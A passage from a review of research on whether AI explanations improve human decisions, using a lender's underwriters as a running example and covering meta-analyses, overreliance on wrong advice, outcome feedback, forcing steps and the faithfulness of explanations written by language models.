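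### The added effect of an explanation

The most direct evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pools 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between options, such as whether a borrower would repay or default, and researchers measured how often they were right.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
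|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be a gain of about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 a gain of about 1 point. The smaller gain amounts to about 9 more correct decisions in every 1,000. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 also means that a random person with explanations outscores a random person with AI support but no explanations about 52.5% of the time. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 only roughly estimates how much the AI's predictions contribute, because the two comparisons draw on partly different studies.

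An effect this small may explain why published results seem to contradict each other. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09. Smaller experiments will usually find nothing significant, and some will find a benefit or harm by chance.

The results vary somewhat more than they would by chance. Haag attributes half of the variation in the comparison with AI-only support to real differences between studies, and concludes that the effect depends heavily on the circumstances. But removing five unusual results out of 68 reduces that share to 15% and barely changes the average. This suggests that large benefits and large harms are both uncommon, but it doesn't prove that the effect is the same everywhere, because removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

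An earlier, smaller study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), reached almost the same conclusion. It found that AI with explanations improved performance, but that explanations had no significant effect compared with AI predictions alone. According to Haag, the earlier study covered nine articles and its estimate was similarly small, so the newer result is significant probably because it includes more data.

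### Weaker studies report larger benefits

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag used a standard checklist to rate how easily flaws in each study's design or reporting could have distorted its results. Common problems were that researchers didn't explain how they assigned participants to groups, or that they excluded some participants afterward. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

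| Risk of bias | Added effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The effect in the low-risk studies is not statistically significant (interval −0.04 to 0.14). Leaving out only the high-risk studies gives an average effect of 0.07, which just misses significance (p = 0.06).

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests partly on four high-risk studies, which may also have used different tasks. When Haag compared AI with explanations against no support, low-risk studies reported larger effects than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be chance. The ratings were also fairly lenient, because a study whose only problem was lacking a published analysis plan still counted as low risk. The best estimate for a lender is probably between 0.05 and 0.09, but the true effect could be zero.

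### The type of explanation

A lender might hope to do better than average by choosing the right kind of explanation. The pooled results offer little guidance:

| Type of explanation | Added effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar past cases and other examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution has a significant effect, but this doesn't show that it works better than the other two types. The differences between the three are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49), and the intervals for the other two are wide and both include 0.11. The counterfactual group is also mixed, because it includes "anchors", which describe the conditions under which the prediction would stay the same rather than a change that would reverse it.

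Haag suggests that the benefit of an explanation depends on how well it fits the task, an idea from cognitive fit theory. For example, a counterfactual might help someone learn how a system responds to changes, but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. This is plausible and consistent with the results at Siemens. The pooled data don't test the theory, though, because the analysis didn't rate how well each explanation fitted its task.

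### What the average leaves out

All of these figures concern decisions with a right or wrong answer, not tasks where people estimate a number, such as a borrower's chance of default or the price of an apartment. Haag also excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after completing a task, so we can learn little from the average about whether explanations teach people to make better decisions later.

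The analysis measures only accuracy, so an explanation that helped underwriters avoid the most expensive mistakes could save a lender money without showing up in the results.

The comparison group also varied. In some studies, AI-only support included the AI's confidence score, while in others people saw only its answer. An explanation probably adds less when people already have the confidence score. The studies also reported too little about the AI's accuracy, the explanations' validity and people's familiarity with AI for Haag to test whether these change the effect.

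### Complementary performance

An explanation may improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the AI's. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) drew attention to this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where they called synergy "complementary performance".

Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations, but in settings where the AI was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and AI together. There, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often, and using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

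Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that people who always agreed with it would do about as well as they did alone. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

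The teams achieved complementary performance both with and without explanations, and explanations did not improve it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Synergy across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

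Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence accounted for the differences between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on both and more on how people and AI divide the work.

This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's comparison because it comes from comparing experiments that included explanations with others that did not, and these may have differed in many other ways. Haag's figure of 0.09 comes mostly from experiments that randomly assigned people to see an explanation or not.

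The relative strength of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, combining them produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team in the data had used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
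| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants were barely better than guessing at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for choosing when to overrule it. This is a hypothesis, because nobody randomly assigned people to be good at a task. If a lender's model is more accurate than its underwriters, as in most of the examples so far, the average result suggests that the underwriters will make the lender's decisions worse unless they have information the model lacks.

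Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis of generative AI looks more favourable to explanations. Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this again compares different experiments, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Because the baseline is people working without AI, the result also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer that came with it.

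### When people learn the right answer

People may fail to use explanations well because most experiments give them no chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that a typical study consisted of a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which means showing participants the correct answer after each case.

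They then estimated synergy with and without this feedback:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows differ by about 0.6, a large gap. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn when the AI is reliable. For example, an underwriter might notice that the model is usually wrong when its main reason is a short credit history, but only if she sees the main reason in an explanation and learns from feedback that the model was wrong.

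The evidence for this is much weaker than the size of the gap suggests. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so even positive synergy is uncertain. The 24 effect sizes come from ten papers at most, and results from the same paper tend to be similar. Most importantly, no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn.

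Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding other study features, such as the type of task, to the analysis, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. On the other hand, most papers report only an average over all cases, including early ones where people hadn't learned anything yet, so these figures could understate the benefit of feedback.

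Most underwriters are closer to the experiments without feedback, because by the time a borrower repays or defaults, they may have forgotten the explanation.

### Separating the prediction from the explanation

Another way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to show it after the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved up to 16 puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, which they could revise after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a paragraph from a language model.

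| | Before the AI's answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points, and the explanation did not raise it further. Confidence rose only after the explanation. Explanations also did not help people notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

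With 27 people, the study couldn't have detected an effect as small as Haag's average. The order of the stages may also have reduced the explanation's effect, because people who have just settled on an answer are often reluctant to change it again. Everyone who got a third look at the puzzle also got an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having more time to think.

A follow-up with 100 people avoided these two problems by giving each person only one kind of support. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. There was no significant difference between showing the AI's answer alone and showing it with an explanation, but each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

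The same researchers did find a large benefit on law school logic questions. People who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. This result also comes from groups of 20, but an average effect near zero can include tasks where explanations help a good deal.

### Time and confidence

If explanations barely change accuracy, their other effects, such as the time they take, matter more. Suppose an underwriter spends 30 seconds reading the explanation for each loan application. For 1,000 applications, that adds up to a little over eight hours. An effect of 0.09 might lead to nine more correct decisions, so the lender would pay for almost an hour of the underwriter's time for each one. That could be worthwhile for mortgages but not for very small loans. Explanations don't always take extra time, since neither the Siemens workers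 nor the radiologists took longer with heatmaps.

Extra confidence is useful only if it comes with better decisions. An underwriter who feels sure is less likely to phone an employer or ask a colleague for a second opinion. If explanations raise her confidence without making her more accurate, as they seemed to do with the puzzles, she may skip these checks on files that need them. A lender that asks its staff whether they like the explanations could easily mistake this confidence for a benefit.

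### Fairness in a parole experiment

Explanations might also make decisions fairer without making them more accurate. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 Americans recruited online, half of them black and half white. The participants, none of them parole experts, decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had adjusted the data so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history.

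Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and how much each input contributed to the bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so following them couldn't help anyone.

To measure fairness, the researchers took the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy on black and white candidates, and did the same for men and women. The table's row for chance is not from the paper.

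| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap between sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Usability (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than those people made alone. But the number of decisions also doubled from each condition to the next, which alone would shrink the gaps. With only eight decisions, a participant who treats everyone alike might by chance be right about three of four black candidates and two of four white ones, a gap of 25 points. Chance gaps like this tend to be smaller over 32 decisions.

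The chance row shows the average gap for imaginary participants who have no bias and a 60% chance of getting each decision right. This gap falls from 27 to 14 points, about as much as the gaps in the experiment. The researchers say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results. The calculation here suggests they would, so the experiment doesn't establish that the charts reduced bias. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in every condition would show whether they do.

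The same problem may affect another reported benefit. The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45.3% when people decided alone to 62.8% with the charts. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if people were right 60% of the time, more than half of their refusals, taken together, must have been correct. The 45.3% average is therefore probably due to participants who refused very few people. Such participants are more common when each person makes only eight decisions.

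The harm to usability is clearer, since ratings fell significantly when the researchers added the chart. Participants' confidence hardly differed between conditions. Daish and colleagues don't report how long people took in each condition, so it is unclear whether the charts slowed them down.

### From online tasks to expert work

The pooled experiments include doctors, but also many students and people recruited online who had never done the task. Evidence on whether this matters is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but their analysis of generative AI found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. Both results concern AI support as a whole, so neither shows whether experts gain more from explanations.

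Some features of the experiments probably make explanations look less useful than they would be at work. A participant who sees a suspicious input usually can't do anything about it, while an underwriter can open the credit file, correct the income and run the model again. She may also know facts the model lacks, which makes seeing what the model used more valuable. And she may work with the same model for years, long enough to learn what its explanations normally look like.

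Other features probably make explanations look more useful. Participants know they are being studied and see perhaps 30 cases, so they may read each explanation carefully. An underwriter on her four-hundredth file of the month may only glance at the first line. Researchers also tend to include many AI errors so that participants have something to catch. The AI was wrong on 40% of the questions in the follow-up puzzle experiment, for example, while a lender's model might be wrong on 10% of applications. At that rate, even a large improvement in spotting errors would add little to overall accuracy.

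Studies of people at work don't yet show which of these matters more. At Siemens, heatmaps helped trained workers only slightly more than they helped untrained people online, which suggests that results from untrained people can carry over to trained workers when the task is a simple visual check. It is less clear that they carry over to lending, where no such check is possible.

A lender could run its own experiment with the three groups described above. It would need about 1,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 78% to 83%. It would need about 26,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an increase from 78% to 79%, and more if some underwriters are much better than others. A trial of ordinary size can therefore show whether explanations greatly improve or worsen decisions, but it can't distinguish the average effect in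 the published studies from no effect.

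## Why explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice, and what reduces it

Explanations can change which mistakes people make without changing average accuracy. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations made participants agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the lender's underwriters respond the same way, they will overrule fewer good recommendations but accept more bad ones.

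Researchers have proposed that an explanation may increase reliance on wrong advice because it makes the AI look competent, makes the decision feel like the AI's responsibility, takes too much effort to check, or draws attention to the variables it displays. These reasons could all hold at once, but they call for different remedies.

### Trust and responsibility

An underwriter who reads the explanation "high debt ratio, two missed payments" may find the reasons sensible and conclude that the system is reliable. She may also feel that she would be less to blame for a bad decision, and either belief gives her less reason to check the recommendation.

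*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas with 200 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. About half, chosen at random, also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants then rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

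Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have competing effects on harmful switches, where someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. People who saw explanations found the AI's reasoning clearer. Those who found it clearer also rated the AI as more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings on each were associated with more harmful switches. But among people who rated the AI's competence and responsibility similarly, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches.

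Only the explanation was randomly assigned, though. Someone who tends to defer to computers may rate the AI as clear, competent and responsible, and also adopt its errors, without the ratings causing the errors. The correlations in the paper imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars than people without them, and 0.1 more helpful ones. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual test. The experiment therefore describes a plausible way that explanations could lead to overreliance, but doesn't establish that they did so here.

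### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. On a reading comprehension question, for example, reading the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation doesn't make the answer easier to check.

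A simplified version of their argument is that an underwriter checks a recommendation when

q · d · B > C

- q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong;
- d is the chance that a check would reveal the error;
- B is what catching an error is worth to her;
- C is what the check costs her.

Suppose a loan officer uses a model that is wrong 10% of the time, a check reveals half of its errors, and catching one is worth an hour of her time. Each check is then worth three minutes on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 60). She won't spend ten minutes searching a long credit file, but she will spend one minute if the explanation links directly to the missed payment it cites. If the model improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, a check is worth 36 seconds, so even someone who sensibly weighs the time against the benefit will check less.

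In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

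These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance without any other intervention. In lending, where an underwriter can verify only the inputs, the lender can make that check easier, for example by placing the payslip beside the income figure. This won't help the underwriter catch errors that come from the model itself.

### Attention and beliefs

Explanations also affect what people look at. In the chocolate factory experiment, people who saw highlights in the wrong place searched the rest of the tray less. According to *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a later paper on explanations for professionals, Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations of individual predictions changed how people processed information. People updated their understanding of the task only when the explanations confirmed what they already believed.

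An underwriter who already distrusts self-employed applicants might therefore grow more confident in that view each time self-employment appears among the reasons for declining, and learn nothing when it lowers the estimate. If the model is wrong about self-employment, she becomes less likely to notice. Confidence can also lead people to reject good advice, as it did at Tapestry, where allocators who thought they understood the readable model overruled its good recommendations.

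### When the explanation is wrong

Sometimes the AI's advice is right but the explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied all four combinations of right and wrong advice and explanations with 136 people, most of whom had some knowledge of birds. A short test divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or the three most similar photographs from the training data. For each participant, the AI was right on six birds and wrong on six, and half of the explanations in each group of six were incorrect.

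The researchers called an explanation correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even if the AI was wrong. A "correct" explanation of a wrong answer could therefore be three photographs of that wrong species. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their answer only 29% of the time if the photographs matched the AI's answer, compared with 57% if the photographs didn't match. Explanations in words didn't have this effect.

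Across all participants, matching explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The main analysis found no significant effect on team accuracy, perhaps because the gains and losses roughly cancel when an AI is right half the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same changes would probably raise accuracy, though people would also accept more of the AI's errors.

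A mismatch between an explanation and its recommendation can even be useful. The AI once mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs in the explanation showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect, yet it pointed to the right answer. An underwriter should treat reasons that don't fit the recommendation as a cue to investigate. A lender that edits its explanations to look more consistent would remove that cue.

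Non-experts did worse with mismatched explanations, especially photographs:

| Non-experts' accuracy with the AI | Matching explanation | Mismatched explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in words | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Similar photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

The harm may continue after people stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on recognising architectural styles, in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while using the AI and later on their own. *Don't Be Fooled*, a study of 160 people, calls the harm from incorrect explanations a "misinformation effect". A lender that trains new underwriters with explanations therefore has an extra reason to test the explanations' fidelity beforehand. It can't count on trainees to notice incorrect ones, because *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also reports that incorrect explanations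 raised trust in some studies and lowered it in others.

### Deciding first and other forcing steps

A forcing step makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. The lender's software could require an underwriter to record her own decision before showing her the model's, or make her wait for the explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several such steps. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing steps reduced reliance on wrong recommendations but also on right ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a lender that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred might pick a less effective one.

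Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a forcing step raises the share of wrong advice that people overrule from 20% to 40%, but lowers the share of right advice that they follow from 98% to 95% (the rates of the two underwriters compared at the start). If the model is right 90% of the time, the accuracy of the final decisions falls by 0.7 percentage points. If the model is right 75% of the time, it rises by 2.75 points. Forcing steps therefore suit cases where the model is weak or its errors are expensive, such as large loans near the cut-off. They also take up staff time.

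Deciding first removed the clear model's disadvantage in the apartment study, but it doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice. Participants in the car-price experiment also decided first, and on average they still made more harmful switches than helpful ones (1.0 versus 0.6 over the 12 cars).

### Showing people the outcome

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people recruited online. Participants first predicted alone whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. They then went through the same couples again with the AI's predictions and could revise their own. Ten couples counted towards the results.

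The researchers assigned people at random to one of six groups. Some received no explanation, some a global one from SHAP and some a local one from LIME. In half of the groups, participants also learned after each revised prediction what the couple had decided. The researchers measured reliance by the weight people gave to the AI:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

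If someone first says 40%, sees that the AI predicts 20% and revises to 35%, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25.

Feedback raised this weight in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects, which were not robust. The table shows how much people's average error fell once they had the AI's predictions:

| | No explanation | Global explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 14.6% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
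| With feedback | 18.5% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The accuracy gain from feedback was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in either. These experiments assigned feedback at random and showed no clear sign that explanations work better with feedback, although Berger and colleagues' pooled results suggested that they do. Ten couples may have been too few for people to learn when the AI was reliable.

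The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying more on it usually helped. That benefit doesn't show that feedback made people better at spotting the AI's errors. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that when following the AI had made a participant's prediction worse, the participant gave it less weight when predicting for the next couple and made a larger error.

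Underwriters could overreact in the same way. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, one in five borrowers with an estimate of 20% will default, so a single default is little reason to distrust it. The lender could report outcomes in groups rather than one at a time, for example that 43 of 200 borrowers with estimates near 20% defaulted. It could also train staff on old loans instead of waiting years for new results.

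### Pointing out where the AI is weak

An underwriter may understand how a model works without knowing where it fails. The lender can find some of its weak areas by comparing error rates for different groups of old loans. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 applications, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 applicants with short credit histories. One underwriter overrules 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones in both groups:

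| | Short credit history | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations she overrules | 12 | 28 |
| Right recommendations she overrules | 7 | 83 |
| Change in correct decisions | +5 | −55 |

If she overrules recommendations in both groups, the lender gets 50 fewer decisions right than it would by following the model alone. If she overrules them only for applicants with short credit histories, the lender gets five more right than the model alone, although she is no better at judging any individual application.

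Some evidence suggests that people respond to such warnings. In the apartment study, a warning about possible outliers also removed the clear model's disadvantage. Matschak and colleagues recommend telling users about the known limits of explanations, but didn't test this.

Warnings also have drawbacks. Underwriters may start to ignore them if they appear on every other file. A warning about short credit histories would also subject young people and recent migrants to more scrutiny, so the lender should check how those applicants fare after it introduces the warning.

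### Evidence for each option, without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed "evaluative AI", which shows evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. For a loan application, the screen might list a long time in the same job and no bankruptcies under "approve", and a high debt ratio and two missed payments under "decline". The underwriter would then weigh the evidence herself.

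This leaves her no recommendation to accept without thinking, but it also removes the part of AI support that seemed to help most in the pooled experiments. If the model is right 90% of the time and the underwriter alone is right 80% of the time, the evidence would have to raise her accuracy by 10 points to match the model. She might also count the items in each list and treat the longer list as a recommendation. A fair test of evaluative AI therefore has to compare it with AI-only support as well as with people working alone.

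### A plain confidence score

Bansal and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from adding an explanation to a confidence score, which is easier to produce and quicker to read than an explanation.

Suppose the lender's model marks 80% of files as high confidence and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. By itself, it is right on 89% of all files. Suppose also that an underwriter would be right on 80% of the low-confidence files. If she followed the model on the high-confidence files and decided the others herself, they would together be right on 92% of all files (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80), without her seeing any explanations. The gain would disappear if the files that are hard for the model were just as hard for her.

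A confidence score can't show her what to check. If a clerk leaves a zero off an applicant's income, the model may give the wrong recommendation with high confidence, and only the explanation would point her to the debt ratio. The score is more useful for choosing which files to examine closely, and the explanation for deciding where in the file to look. But she should still glance at the main inputs on high-confidence files.

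### Global explanations before the work begins

*Knowing (Not) to Know* tests whether a global explanation can help professionals decide which cases to give to an AI. In its two experiments, participants chose whether to make each prediction themselves or delegate it to the AI, without first seeing what the AI would predict. Where the law allows it, a lender could similarly let underwriters choose which applications to leave to the model.

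In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments from eight characteristics, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the real price, and the ten best participants each won €50. Before starting, a random half of the agents saw a SHAP chart for each characteristic, showing how it affected the AI's predictions, along with three worked examples. The others saw the same examples with only the AI's predictions. All participants had to price even the apartments they delegated, so delegating didn't save them work.

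| | No explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Predictions they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments they delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €478,000 | €290,000 |
| Average error on apartments they delegated | €130,000 | €92,000 |
| Average error overall | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The explanation made agents less overconfident, and they delegated more. It didn't significantly change their own accuracy or how accurate they thought the AI was. The researchers conclude that agents became better at recognising which apartments they would price badly.

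The average errors fit this conclusion. If agents had only delegated more often, and the average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, the overall error would have fallen to about €290,000. It fell much further, so most of the improvement came from lower errors within each group. Agents also made one of their four choices before seeing any details of the apartment, and explanations didn't reduce errors there. We would expect this if explanations help people choose which cases to delegate but don't make them better at pricing.

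That check isn't conclusive, because the difference between choices with and without details was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Each agent also priced just four apartments, so a few very expensive ones could have greatly affected the averages.

Even with the explanation, agents did worse than the AI alone, which had an average error of €114,000. Assigning each apartment to either an agent or the AI, whichever would price it better, would have reduced the error to €92,000, so synergy was possible.

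The second experiment was closer to the lender's situation. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, then excluded 48 for inattention. The remaining 152 predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 real loans, half of which had ended in default. With the explanation, participants delegated 59.1% of the loans, compared with 53.5% without it, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0% (p = 0.042). The gap between their expected and actual accuracy shrank from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

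Participants also became slightly better at telling easy loans from hard ones. The researchers had measured the difficulty of each loan in an earlier study:

| | Accuracy in the earlier study | Confidence, no explanation | Confidence, global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

The gap in people's confidence between easier and harder loans grew from 2.3 points to 5.2, but their accuracy differed by 34 points, so they still had little idea which loans they would get wrong.

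Confidence fell mainly among people who said that the AI's approach differed from their own. For example, an underwriter who has never considered whether applicants are new customers might see that the model weights this heavily and begin to doubt her judgment of new customers. This could explain why global explanations reduced overconfidence here, while the local explanations in Bauer and colleagues' work reinforced existing beliefs.

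The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Participants rated the similarity after seeing the explanation, and the researchers compared only some of them with the whole control group. People who are unsure of themselves may also be more likely to say that the AI works differently. The control group saw no charts, so perhaps any complicated chart would have lowered confidence. Giving the control group irrelevant charts would test this.

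The remedy also lowered participants' confidence on the easier loans, where most people do well without help. The researchers warn that some experts may become too cautious and delegate work they are good at. This would be especially harmful if the model had learned a false pattern, because an underwriter who was right to disagree with its recommendation might start to doubt herself.

Unlike the feedback experiments, both of these experiments tested professionals on tasks related to their work. Reading the charts once, before work begins, would take much less time than reading an explanation for every application. But participants never saw the AI's prediction before making their own, so the experiments don't show whether global explanations help people reject a wrong recommendation.

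## Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of SHAP shares into a paragraph that an underwriter can read in ten seconds. It can also make the recommendation itself and give its own reasons. Either way, the underwriter might see "decline, because of a high debt ratio and two missed payments", but only the SHAP paragraph describes a calculation that exists separately from the text. A lender could also show the reasoning that some language models write before they answer, known as chain-of-thought or reasoning text.

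| Text | What ties it to the computation | How a user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised attribution: a language model describes another model's SHAP shares | The table of shares it received | Compare the text with the table |
| Self-justification: a language model gives reasons for its own recommendation | Very little, since the same model produced both but usually wrote the reasons after the answer | Check the reasons against documents, or change an input and run the model again |
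| Reasoning text: what a language model writes before its answer | The answer comes after the text and can depend on it, but may also depend on things the text leaves out | Plant a hint in the input and see whether the text mentions it |

The PhD thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is whether it makes sense to people, utility is whether it helps them do what they want to do, and faithfulness is the usual word for fidelity in research on language models. Fluent text is nearly always plausible, so its plausibility is not evidence of its utility or faithfulness.

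### Putting attributions into words

Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 31% risk of default. The average risk is 10%, missed payments add 14 percentage points, the debt ratio adds 10, and twelve years in the same job subtract 3. A language model writes that the applicant was a poor risk "because of missed payments, high debts and twelve years with one employer". This explanation has the right inputs and values, but it wrongly says that the twelve years in the job raised the risk.

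*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a way to catch such errors. A language model reads the finished paragraph and extracts each input's rank, sign and value, leaving the value blank if the paragraph doesn't state one. The system compares these with the original SHAP table, reports every mismatch and sends corrections back. The extraction can also go wrong, so a lender should check a sample by hand. An underwriter can compare the paragraph with the table in a few seconds if the two are side by side.

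*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that in 86% of sign errors, the language model presented an input that had helped the applicant as a reason for the adverse decision. Sign accuracy was lowest on German Credit, the loan data that several studies above also used. Three entries that sound bad but had favourable SHAP shares accounted for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini ranked checking-account status first regardless of its SHAP rank.

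The language models sometimes wrote what a lender would expect instead of what the table contained. This is a bad kind of error for an underwriter, because the explanation would hide an input that pushes the estimate in a surprising direction, which is one of the things she is looking for. Mistakes in ranking were milder, since 82% of them only reordered the correct top three inputs. According to the study, the entries that trigger errors are also more common in some groups of people than in others, so some groups get worse explanations.

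The two most expensive models in the study were the most faithful, but a lender may not need a language model here. A fixed template that fills in the input, the value and "raised" or "lowered" can't get the sign wrong if the table is right. Any flaw in the SHAP shares also affects the explanation, even if the paragraph matches the table perfectly.

### Reasons for the model's own answer

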